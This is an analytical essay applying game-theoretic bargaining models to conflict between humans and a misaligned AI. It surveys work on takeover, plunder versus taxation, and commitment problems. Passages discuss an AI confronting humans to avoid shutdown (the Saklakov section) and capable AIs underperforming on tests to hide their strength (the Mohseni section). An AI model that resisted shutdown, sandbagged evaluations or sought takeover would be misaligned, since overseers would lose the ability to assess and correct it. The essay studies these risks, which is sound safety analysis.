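Paying someone to stop causing trouble is a bargain made under threat, and political scientists have a standard model of such bargains, which James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree to its likely outcome without fighting. Fearon argued that a country's expectation of gain explains little about why it went to war unless we also know why the two sides couldn't find a deal they both preferred. Similarly, an AI that would win a war against humans would still need a reason to fight rather than make a deal.

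### A deal that both sides prefer

Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can fight over it, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each expects $50 − $20 = $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Now suppose that humanity and an AI are in dispute over all the world's resources, which count as 1. The AI would win a war with probability *p*. War destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. (Fearon subtracts a separate cost of fighting from each side. The version with a destroyed share comes from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*.) The possible deals follow in three steps:

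- The AI expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, so it accepts any deal that gives it at least that much.
- Humans expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) from war and accept any deal that leaves them at least that much. The AI can therefore get at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).
- Subtracting the AI's minimum from its maximum gives 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) − *p*(1 − *d*) = 1 − (1 − *d*) = *d*.

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, and its width equals the share that war would destroy. If war destroys anything, some deal is better for both sides than fighting, however strong the AI is and however little it cares about humans. This result makes precise the economists' expectation that the losses from conflict would prevent war.

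| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | AI's share in a deal | Humans' share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% to 99% | 1% to 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% to 99% | 1% to 2% |

In the last row, peace is still the rational choice for both sides, but it leaves humans almost nothing. They can gain at most 1% of the world's resources by negotiating instead of fighting. If humans could never get the other 98% back, this would be a takeover without violence.

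The model also gives no assurance that people would keep what they own today. Humans now own practically everything, so an AI that expected to win a war would have reason to demand more. Powell shows that when both sides know the odds and war is the only alternative, conceding the least the other side would accept is better than fighting, however large the concession. Humans who conceded that much to the AI would keep 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), which is *d* more than they would expect from war. An AI with a 99% chance of winning could get 98% of everything this way.

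Fearon's result needs three assumptions. The first is that both sides know there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. The second is that neither side likes gambling, so neither would turn down half of the resources for an even chance of all or nothing. The third is that the resources can be divided in any proportion. Powell argues that the last two matter less than they seem to. Two sides that want an indivisible prize, or that enjoy a gamble, could draw lots with the same odds as the war and save what the war would destroy. Fearon mentions that Mafia families seem to have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery only works if the loser honours the result. Peace then depends mostly on whether the sides agree about the odds and can trust each other to keep a deal.

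### Barnett's case for negotiation

Matthew Barnett expects AI to push wages very low in the long run, but he is much more optimistic about avoiding war. In April 2024 he argued in comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AIs would probably compromise with humans. He pointed out that economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as caring nothing for each other, and that these models rarely predict that war will be the norm. He added that the models allow for foreign goals and greater power, the reasons people usually give for thinking AI is different.

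Barnett also asks people whether genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, would try to disempower ordinary humans. Most expect trade and compromise, even if these newcomers became vastly more capable. Those who expect worse from AI tend to say it's because the newcomers, unlike AI, would share human values. Barnett answers that the cost of war explains peace in these models, and shared values play no part.

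He thinks it "highly likely" that humans will at some point trade with AIs that don't share their exact values. But if transformative AI (AI that matters at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) arrives this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%. That figure covers all the futures he considers possible, including those in which AIs are friendly or too weak to threaten anyone. If only half of those futures contained a misaligned AI able to destroy humanity, the chance of extinction in that half would be 10%.

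One critic accepted that such an AI would negotiate, but asked how much humans would get. They could get no more than the AI would have to spend to remove them, just as a homeowner would pay ants no more to leave than it would cost to remove them. The formula gives the same limit. Humans can keep at most 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), which is *d* when the AI is certain to win. If removing humanity would use up a thousandth of the world's resources, humans can bargain for a thousandth at most.

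The economist Garett Jones has suggested that there are grounds for optimism because powerful people today mostly trade with the powerless instead of destroying them. *AGI and War* replies that killing people today would destroy most of the prize, because people are the most valuable thing in the economy. AI that could replace human workers would make *d* much smaller.

Barnett has suggested that humans might live well even on a very small share, and the discussion used 0.01% as an example. If the economy grew ten-thousandfold, 0.01% of it would equal everything people have now. The critic replied that the share has to keep people alive long before then. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would take up about 4% of the world's land, and farming alone now uses about a third of it. An AI that wanted to expand would also value resources most in the early years, when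 a delay would reduce its later growth the most. This is a good objection, but in those years an AI would also depend most on factories and power stations that humans run. It would then lose more from a war, so humans could ask for a larger share.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the critic's point by comparing the peaceful bargain with the world before AI. In the model's main formula, if AI makes resources twenty times as productive in human hands, people can live as well as before on a twentieth of them. An AI that cares nothing for humans would leave them that much only if two sources of leverage together exceeded a twentieth: the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation, and the damage humans could do if talks failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce. Humans could have enough leverage over an AI that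 would lose 30% of its output without their help. If the AI needed nothing from them, they would have to be able to do damage equal to more than 5% of its potential output, and the same damage becomes a smaller fraction as the AI grows.

Failed talks needn't lead to violence in this model. An AI that outbid people for land and energy would also leave them worse off. Mohseni concedes that people would keep what they had if an AI could get what it wanted without using any of it. Growth also helps people because it reduces the share they need, so the result depends on whether that share falls faster than their leverage does.

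### Disagreement about who would win

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (*AI and Society*, 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's model to reach a gloomier conclusion than Barnett's. He argues that the usual conditions for peace may be missing between humans and AIs. According to his online summary, the paper was partly inspired by an exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk.

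Goldstein considers only AIs with roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and he thinks much stronger ones would make strategy irrelevant, just as explaining why people step on ant-hills doesn't require a theory of war. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's costs of conflict shrink. In Fearon's model a bargaining range remains, but as *p* approaches 1 and *d* approaches 0, it shrinks towards the point where the AI gets everything. Goldstein's arguments therefore apply to a period when humans still have something substantial to bargain with.

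Goldstein's preprint mistakenly puts the top of the bargaining range at (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what humans expect from war. If the odds are even and war destroys 20% of what is at stake, this formula would put both ends of the range at 40%, leaving nothing to bargain over. The correct upper limit in this example is 60%, and his arguments don't depend on the mistake.

His first worry is that the two sides will disagree about the AI's chance of winning. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources, and the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning while humans think it has a 50% chance. The AI demands at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the resources, and humans insist on keeping at least 0.5 × 80% = 40%. These demands add up to 112%, so no deal can satisfy both.

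In general, let *a* be the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning, *h* the human estimate of the AI's chance, and *d* the fraction that war destroys. Both sides' demands can be met only if *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*) is no more than 1, so *a* − *h* can be at most *d*/(1 − *d*). When war destroys 20%, the two sides can disagree by up to 25 percentage points and still find a deal. When it destroys 1%, they can disagree by only about one point. Peace is therefore fragile when war would destroy little, as well as less valuable to the weaker side.

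Goldstein gives many reasons to expect large disagreements about who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought such a war before, and biological weapons that kill people would do nothing to software. AIs may analyse evidence in unfamiliar ways, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may be sure they would win. In the exchange with Barnett, Dai imagined an AI that put its chances at 99% while humans thought the odds were even. Barnett answered that human governments are irrational too, yet most of the world is at peace at any given time. Dai pointed out that governments can learn from a long record of wars between humans.

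Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan to explain why the side with better information often can't correct the other's mistake. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack. An AI that knew of a weakness in human defences would face the same problem, because people would fix the weakness as soon as the AI revealed it.

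Mohseni adds a reason for AIs to hide their strength. Suppose humans would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are rare enough and deception has a small enough downside for them, every highly capable AI that values continuing does better by performing badly in tests. Test results showing low capability would then no longer reassure anyone. Even AIs that care about humans would have this reason to deceive, so catching an AI in deception wouldn't prove that it had bad intentions. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

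### Promises that a stronger AI would break

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war can still fight because of a commitment problem. Both would prefer a deal to war, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. A shift in power is the clearest cause. Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 units of resources in each of two rounds. A war in the first round would settle the division for both rounds and destroy 10% of the resources in each. The AI has a 20% chance of winning in the first round and will have a 90% chance in the second.

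If humans fight now, they expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 units a round, or 144 in total, and the AI expects 36. Both would do better with a deal that gave humans 75 units a round and the AI 25, for totals of 150 and 50. But in the second round the AI could expect 0.9 × 90 = 81 units from a war, so it would no longer settle for 25. Humans could then keep 19 units at most. Even if the AI let them have all 100 units in the first round, they would end up with 119, less than the 144 they expect from fighting now, so they attack. The AI also loses from the attack, so it would commit to the 75–25 deal if it could.

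Fearon calls this preventive war and quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell calculated that when the bargaining goes on indefinitely and both sides are patient, war follows if the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) in a single step. This is the same limit as for disagreement about the odds. When war destroys 10%, the limit is about 11 percentage points.

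The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how fast the AI gains power. If its chance of winning a war rose from 20% to 90% in seven steps of ten points, no step would exceed the limit. Humans could avoid war by giving up a little more each time, but would still end up with between 9% and 19% of the resources. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. In this model, slower growth can prevent a war, but humans keep their share only if the AI's power stops rising.

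Goldstein expects the shift in power to be fast, because AIs improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may speed up their own development. Some possible bargains would also change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, and letting an AI improve itself would weaken humans relative to it. A compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would still give the AI slightly more power, which it could use to demand more.

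In the two-round example, humans start the war because their power is declining, and on the stated odds they usually win. The model assumes that humans can act as one, but no single body decides for humanity, and the companies that build AI profit when it becomes more capable, so actual humans might not act in time. If nobody acts while humans are strong, the same shift in power leads to a bad settlement for them later, without a war.

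Mohseni studies a version in which humans can halt the development of more independent AI instead of going to war. They halt when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. Both sides can then lose gains that a trustworthy promise would have secured. An AI that cared enough about humans would solve the problem, as would a device that bound it to future terms. But the device would have to bind an AI that may one day outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni recommends building it while humans can still halt development, because its terms must also be bargained over and will get worse for humans as AI gains power.

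Governments would face the same difficulty with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries if AI gave it overwhelming power. Even substantial commitments might not be enough, because the United States could gain more by exploiting its lead than by keeping them. Other governments might also believe that American leaders meant well now but doubt that they still would once they had such power.

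### Striking first to avoid shutdown

An advantage from attacking first also makes promises hard to keep. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Suppose an AI would win with probability *f* if it struck first and *g* if humans did, and war would destroy a share *d* of what is at stake. To keep the peace, a deal must give each side at least what it could expect from a surprise attack, which is possible only if *f* − *g* is at most *d*/(1 − *d*). When war destroys 10%, a first-strike advantage of more than about 11 percentage points rules out a stable peace, even though both sides would prefer one.

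Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused war by themselves. European leaders greatly overestimated the value of attacking first in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks these advantages mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by leaving fewer workable deals. But an AI that humans can switch off may gain an unusually large advantage by acting first, because it can't fight back once it is off.

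Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on this temptation. An AI earns 1 unit of reward in each period and faces a chance *s* of permanent shutdown. It can accept the risk, or pay a cost *C* and miss one period's reward to remove human control for good. Its discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much it values the next period relative to this one. The values of the two choices are:

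- cooperation: 1/(1 − γ(1 − *s*))
- confrontation: γ/(1 − γ) − *C*

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown each period, cooperation is worth about 50 periods' reward to the AI and confrontation is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is what the AI loses by fighting. The AI therefore confronts humans if *C* is less than about 49. For a less patient AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the threshold is only about 3.7. Saklakov then lets humans respond and concludes that if the AI loses nothing by fighting, no peaceful equilibrium is stable, because people who expect an attack will try to shut the AI down first.

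The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that confrontation always succeeds and that humans can only trust the AI or attack it, so they can't offer it anything. Fearon's question is what stops the two sides from making a deal. In Saklakov's model, the AI's only gain from takeover is safety from shutdown, which humans could offer by making shutdown less likely. If the chance of shutdown fell from 1% to 0.1%, cooperation would be worth about 91 units to the AI, and it would confront humans only if the cost of confrontation was below 8. If the chance were zero, it would have no reason to fight. But humans would be giving up a means of control in return for peace, and the AI would have to believe that they wouldn't change their minds.

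### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining worry is about how a war would escalate. Enemies often hold back because they recognise the same limits without having to negotiate them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious stopping places focal points. Examples are a coastline, a national border, or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein gives these payoffs for two sides that must each choose between limited and total war:

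| | Opponent fights a limited war | Opponent fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| You fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| You fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Limited war is the better choice only if you think your opponent is more likely than not to hold back too. Human enemies can build that confidence because both have cities and civilians to lose, and each knows that the other could retaliate against them. AIs may have no civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities, so there might be no obvious limit that means the same to both sides.

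Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike. AIs could have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or the two sides could publish "price lists" that matched each human city to a cluster of computers. He also favours giving AIs property and contract rights, so they would have more to lose from war. A territory might help contain a war, but it would also give AIs a secure base, which could shift the balance of power that makes peace possible.

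### When highly capable agents still fight

AIs might be much better than governments at solving these problems. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton describes how one AI could let another inspect copies of it to check its intentions. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. These methods would help least between AIs and humans, because people can't offer copies of themselves for inspection and may not understand what they find inside an AI.

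Clifton gives three reasons why even AIs might fail to avoid war through transparency and trustworthy promises. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and an AI that stopped to do it might fall behind its rivals. AIs might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they learned how to make trustworthy promises. And some agents may be so complex that nobody could verify how willing they are to fight without running simulations that require a great deal of computation.

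Being able to make binding commitments can even cause a war. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so the other could reasonably hope to get 60% in a deal. But if each binds itself to accept no less than 60% before it learns what the other has done, their demands add up to 120% and neither can back down. Clifton suggests that agents could make their commitments conditional, with a fallback procedure if their demands are incompatible. Until such methods work well, more credible commitments could make things worse by encouraging agents to issue threats that they then have to carry out.

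An AI's goals also affect how much it loses by going to war. An AI that wanted its opponent to lose would count damage to the opponent as partly making up for its own losses, so it would prefer fewer deals to fighting. Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to be so spiteful that it loses nothing overall from conflict. But training that rewards agents for beating their opponents could produce milder forms of spite, because an agent can get ahead of its opponent by accepting a loss that hurts the opponent more.

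## A formal model in which a stronger AI chooses between trading and taking

Bargaining theory explains why two sides that can hurt each other might settle, but it offers little to people facing an AI so strong that they could barely damage it. The economist Henry Thompson asks whether such an AI would still have selfish reasons to leave them something. In November 2025, Cowen shared Thompson's paper in the Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* as an example of the modelling he had been asking for. He added that the aim was to build a literature and that no single paper should be treated as the final word.

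Unlike the 2024 theorem about a murderous consumer, Thompson's model accounts for the fact that people produce something every year, so an AI that robs them today loses some of what they would have made later. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which require zinc, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or take it. Thompson starts with humans who can punish theft and then weakens their position in three steps.

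### When humans can punish theft

The AI moves first and either buys zinc from humans or steals it. If it steals, humans can do nothing or punish the AI at some loss to themselves, for example by capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, but suppose, for illustration, that the AI gains 100 from an unpunished theft, gains 20 from buying, and loses 50 if humans punish it. Humans lose 60 if they do nothing about a theft and 30 if they recover the zinc and punish the AI. They would therefore punish a theft, and since the AI can predict this, it buys.

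If humans would lose 80 by punishing the theft, they would let it pass, so the AI would steal. Small thefts are therefore harder to deter than large ones, and Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time, unless people punished small thefts at a loss to discourage later ones.

Thompson also assumes that punishment always works. If it worked only some of the time, the AI in this example would steal unless it expected to be caught in more than about 53% of attempts. Deterring theft this way is ordinary law enforcement and resembles Hanson's lawful capitalism, but the dispute about takeover is mostly about what happens when the law is too weak.

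### When humans can flee to a rival

Thompson next assumes the AI is too strong for people to punish. Equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas, and people can move part of their zinc production to one of those areas. Each year the local AI can buy zinc, take all of it, or "skim" by taking some and leaving enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, people leave for good.

Let *S* be what the AI gains by taking everything this year, *T* what it gains each year by skimming, and *s* what it gains each year after plundering. As before, the discount factor γ is how much the AI values next year relative to this one.

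- Skimming every year is worth *T* + γ*T* + γ²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − γ).
- Taking everything is worth *S* this year and *s* in every later year, or *S* + γ*s*/(1 − γ).
- Skimming is at least as good if *T*/(1 − γ) ≥ *S* + γ*s*/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives γ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the AI's discount factor must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67, for skimming to be worth at least as much as plundering. The AI gains an extra 60 this year by plundering but loses 30 in every later year. If its discount factor is 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and plundering 190, so it skims. At 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and plundering 110, so it plunders.

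The AI never buys anything, because Thompson assumes that buying gains it less than any kind of theft, including what it can still get after plundering. That assumption may be too pessimistic, because people who are paid might work much harder than people who are robbed. If buying brought the AI 45 a year in this example, it would buy instead of skimming.

Other assumptions are more favourable to humans. Fleeing helps only if the rival takes less. Thompson assumes it does, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. People must also be able to take what the AI values with them, as an engineer can take her skills. An AI that wants land, mines and electricity loses little when people leave. The rivals might also agree not to compete for people.

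### When one AI rules alone

For the case where people have nowhere to flee, Thompson relies on an idea from Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had wondered why many people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to the roving bandits he fought. A roving bandit takes everything because he will soon be gone. A "stationary bandit" gets more by taking only part of each harvest, because people who keep the rest have a reason to plant again. He also gains by protecting them from other thieves.

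Olson calls this stake in a society's total output an "encompassing interest". A ruler who collects a third of any extra income will pay for roads or police as long as the last dollar he spends raises national income by at least three dollars.

An encompassing interest doesn't make a ruler generous. Suppose people would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and output falls by one unit for every percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50%. He then takes 25 of the 50 units produced, which leaves people with a quarter of what they would have had without taxes. Olson expects rulers to set the rate that collects the most, and he compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

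In Thompson's version, humans make no choices. The AI can buy, tax or take everything. If it takes everything, people lose most of their reason to produce, so its later gains fall from *T* to *s*. The condition for restraint is the same as before, and Thompson expects an AI to meet it because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

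A long-lived AI could still lose power, though. Olson points out that a king who expects to rule for only one more year has reason to confiscate whatever he can. An AI that expects a newer system to replace it has the same incentive. In the example, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would plunder if it had more than about a one in three chance of losing power each year. It would therefore trade even if its power were quite insecure, at least with these numbers.

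Humans might be the threat to the AI's power. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Cowen doubted that Olson's stationary bandit was so much better than a roving one. Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power more than revenue. A ruler with a lot to lose may also hold on to power more tightly because he fears that richer and freer subjects would overthrow him.

Humans cannot rebel in Thompson's model, but adding that possibility is easy. Suppose the AI has a discount factor of 0.9, and plundering people leaves them too weak to overthrow it. If there were no risk of rebellion, taxing people would be worth more than twice as much to the AI as plundering them. But if taxed people had more than about a 12% chance of overthrowing the AI each year, it would do better to plunder them.

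### When machines could make better use of the land

The result depends most on *s*, the AI's yearly gain after plunder. In the example, people produce 100 units a year and the AI can tax away 40. After plunder it gets only 10 a year, because people who have lost everything produce little. But an AI that gets rid of people also gets their land and energy. If its machines could use these to produce 50 units a year, *s* would be 50, and the required discount factor would be 60/50 = 1.2. A discount factor cannot be above 1, so the AI would plunder however patient it was.

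| AI's yearly gain after plunder (*s*) | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.20 (impossible) |

When *s* is higher than *T*, patience makes things worse for humans because it widens plunder's advantage over taxing. If *s* is 50 and the AI's discount factor is 0.9, plundering is worth 550 and taxing 400. At a discount factor of 0.99, plundering is worth 5,050 and taxing 4,000. Thompson's argument that an AI would be patient is then a reason to expect plunder.

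Humans can't always solve this by paying more tax. Suppose they produce 100 units and need 30 to stay alive and able to work. The AI can then collect at most 70 a year. If machines could produce more than 70 with the same land and energy, the AI would do better without people at any tax rate. An AI that cares only about its own gains therefore has a lasting reason to keep humans only if

human output > what humans need + what the AI could produce with the resources they occupy.

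Better technology could raise human output, but it would also raise what machines could produce without humans. In the earlier letter-writing example, the energy that kept one person alive for a day could run five AI workers, which wrote 25 times as many letters. An AI that could use the energy that way would gain nothing by keeping the person alive to tax them.

Thompson answers that comparative advantage would lead the AI to leave zinc production to humans. But this again requires computing power to stay scarce, and it doesn't account for the resources that humans use. Olson describes how hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own subsistence to be worth guarding. An AI in that position would have no economic reason to enslave people or to leave them on land it wanted.

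However, the condition is easy to meet while an AI depends on people to run mines, chip factories and power stations, because its gain after plunder could be close to zero and plunder might even destroy the AI. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect restraint until machines can run the economy themselves, and a much weaker one afterwards.

Thompson concludes that an AI would take everything only if punishment, escape and patience all failed at once. This is wrong when *s* is higher than *T*, because a patient AI would then plunder too. Punishment and escape could also both fail if one AI became far stronger than everyone else.

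He also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing humans own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to do less harm, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But they would have nothing to pay with, because the AI wants nothing they own.

### Survival under an AI's rule

If humans can't punish the AI, it skims when they have somewhere to flee and taxes them when they don't, but it never trades. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people instead of taxing them. He argues that its self-interest would still protect them from pointless cruelty, and that a patient owner would give them food, healthcare and education if this raised their output.

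Thompson argues against the view that a misaligned superintelligence will destroy humanity, and his model gives a reason to doubt that view. But the model assumes that a takeover has already happened and describes how the new ruler would behave, because an AI that rules alone and taxes people as it likes has the lasting control that defines a takeover. Even people who can flee can only choose which AI will take from them. Humans are in charge only in the case where they can punish theft, and in that case Thompson assumes that the AI is weak enough to punish.

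An encompassing interest also gives the AI a reason to protect total output, but not every person. An owner who wants output has a reason to feed and educate a child who will work later, but no reason to support someone who will never again produce more than they consume. If a smaller population on less land would leave a larger surplus, the AI would prefer that. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, so his model can't show who would survive.

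He suggests that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax or a fair legal process, because people who felt secure would produce more. Olson is more doubtful about such promises, because an absolute ruler can overrule any judge, so subjects can never completely trust him. People living under an AI would have a further reason for doubt, since better machines could one day make *s* higher than *T*.

### When the AI has only one chance to take

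In Thompson's last case, the AI can take from humans only once, perhaps because many AIs have uncertain claims to the same zinc. It has no future tax revenue to lose, so it has less reason to hold back. Thompson adapts a game from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), in which African villagers kept few goods that armed traders could steal and sold the traders future goods on credit.

Humans first choose whether to produce a large stock of zinc or only enough for their own needs. If they produce a large stock, the AI takes it. If they produce little, the AI can steal what there is, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later.

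Suppose trade is worth 50 to the AI before discounting, ignoring humans is worth 40, and stealing their small stock is worth 10. The AI pays now and receives the zinc later, so the value of trade is 50 multiplied by the AI's discount factor. It pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 0.8. Otherwise it ignores humans, who live on what little they produce. Humans don't have to organise a strike to keep production low, because the AI would rob anyone who built up a large stock.

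If the AI pays, humans get the best payoff in the model, the same as when they could punish theft. Under a permanent ruler, they pay tax forever. According to Thompson's abstract, human welfare gets worse with each extension of the model, but here it recovers because the game leaves out important costs and choices.

Thompson's model leaves out the effort of human labour. If humans take the advance and produce nothing, the AI returns and seizes what little they own. Thompson assumes this is enough to keep them honest, but cheating also saves them the work. Suppose the advance is worth 50 to them, making the zinc takes effort they would pay 20 to avoid, and the AI can seize goods worth 10. Honest producers end up with 30 and cheats with 40. Humans would therefore cheat, and an AI that expected this wouldn't pay the advance.

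The AI could prevent cheating by threatening something worse than seizure. But it could then use the same threat to make people produce zinc without pay, which Thompson's game doesn't allow. Withholding production therefore gives people power only if the AI can take goods but can't force them to work.

People also can't withhold things that already exist, such as land, mines and power stations. If the AI could gain 60 by taking those, it would take them however little zinc people produced. Leeson makes a similar point about villages where traders wanted slaves, because a village could not avoid having people in it.

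### An AI that could not control its helpers

Thompson's last three cases begin with an AI that is already overwhelmingly strong. Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) had asked whether a paperclip-making AI would risk becoming that strong. He starts with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources takes everything.

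Gans then assumes that building strength takes resources. The AI starts with no strength, so it has to take resources from the weakest humans and use them to become strong enough to rob others. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it has everything. So far, the model supports the fear of takeover.

The result changes when Gans adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem with this power-seeking AI that humans have with the paperclip AI. The power-seeking AI would have different goals and more power, and would take the paperclip AI's resources. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the power-seeking AI on. It is willing to switch on AIs that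 research better ways of making paperclips, because they can't seize anything from it.

An AI that never gains the power to take has to get its resources through trade. But an AI that never robbed anyone could still outbid people for land and energy, as in Barnett's account of falling wages. Gans therefore goes too far in concluding that the existence of a paperclip AI can't make humans worse off.

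The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a broader version of the argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023). He argues that improved AIs would threaten the originals in the same way that smarter-than-human AIs threaten humans, so most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He accepts that humans might still build dangerous AIs without AI help.

Gans recognises that his result fails if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent and can ensure it keeps its original goals. He doesn't claim to know whether that is possible. A reader discussing his work in *AI and the paperclip problem* argued that an AI could copy the code for its own goal much more easily than humans could write their values as code. Another replied that an AI might have a goal somewhere in its code without being able to extract and reuse it.

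The first reader also pointed out that the AI might be willing to gamble. Gans's proof assumes that the paperclip AI is certain to lose everything to its helper. Suppose instead that the AI can either safely make a million paperclips or switch on a successor that will make a trillion if it shares the AI's goal and none if it doesn't. An AI that values every paperclip equally would switch on the successor if the chance that it shared the goal were better than one in a million. Humans who are unsure whether they have solved alignment can wait for others with similar values to solve it, but a paperclip AI has no reason to expect anyone else to pursue its goal. An AI that cared less and less about each additional paperclip would be more cautious.

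Thompson cites Gans but leaves out this control problem. His AI acts as a single agent and faces no risk that its helpers will turn on it. Yet an AI that taxed billions of people would probably need many other AIs to watch them and collect the taxes. The risk of losing control of those helpers might stop an AI from building the force it needed to rule.

For an AI that already rules, the same risk makes taxation less attractive. If it had to spend 32 units a year to collect 40 safely, it would keep only 8, less than the 10 it would get after plunder in the original example. But it would also have to control any machines it used to replace people, which would reduce its gain from getting rid of people. The control problem therefore gives a ruling AI a reason to keep humans only if they are easier for it to control than the machines.

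## Whether AIs would have reason to respect contracts and human property

An AI that has to rely on helpers it can't fully control faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do some work, but the agent has its own interests and the principal can't see how hard it is trying. In his 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen suggested that contracts might solve the problem with AIs as they can with people. If AIs are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff and not how much it varies, people might get a "first-best result", as good as if they could see everything. If AIs are risk-averse, they will shirk somewhat, and if they stop working altogether, people may stop investing in them.

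### A contract that makes an AI work hard

Cowen didn't spell out the result he was relying on, but an example shows how it works. Suppose an AI runs an online shop. The owner sees the revenue but not the AI's effort, and the revenue depends partly on luck.

| | Average revenue | Cost of effort to the AI | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| High effort | 100 | 30 | 70 |

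If the owner pays a fixed wage, the AI chooses low effort, because working harder costs it 20 and earns it nothing. It also chooses low effort if it gets 40% of the revenue, because low effort would leave it with 24 − 10 = 14 and high effort with 40 − 30 = 10. But if the AI pays the owner a fixed fee of 60 and keeps all the revenue, it makes 10 on average from high effort and loses 10 from low effort. It therefore works hard, and the owner gets 60 without having to monitor it.

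This works because the fee is the same whatever the AI does. The AI gets the revenue minus its effort and the fee, so it does best by maximising revenue minus effort, which is also the total that it and the owner have to share. A risk-averse AI would want the owner to bear some of the risk, but it would then keep a smaller share of the revenue and have less reason to work.

The arrangement fails if the owner can't collect the fee. The AI still has every reason to work hard, but it keeps the whole 70. The owner could demand the fee in advance, but an AI that owns nothing can't pay, and an AI that had paid would need protection from an owner who took the shop back. The contract therefore needs someone who can enforce it against both sides.

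Hanson has used research on principals and agents to argue that abler AIs needn't leave people worse off. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing agents to manage a kingdom, and says it is far from obvious that the child does worse with smarter ones. A reader objected that agents betray their principals in politics all the time, and that this research assumes institutions strong enough to deter a powerful AI. Hanson answered that models with fallible principals and perfectly rational agents don't show huge extra losses, and that the research usually doesn't model norms or laws.

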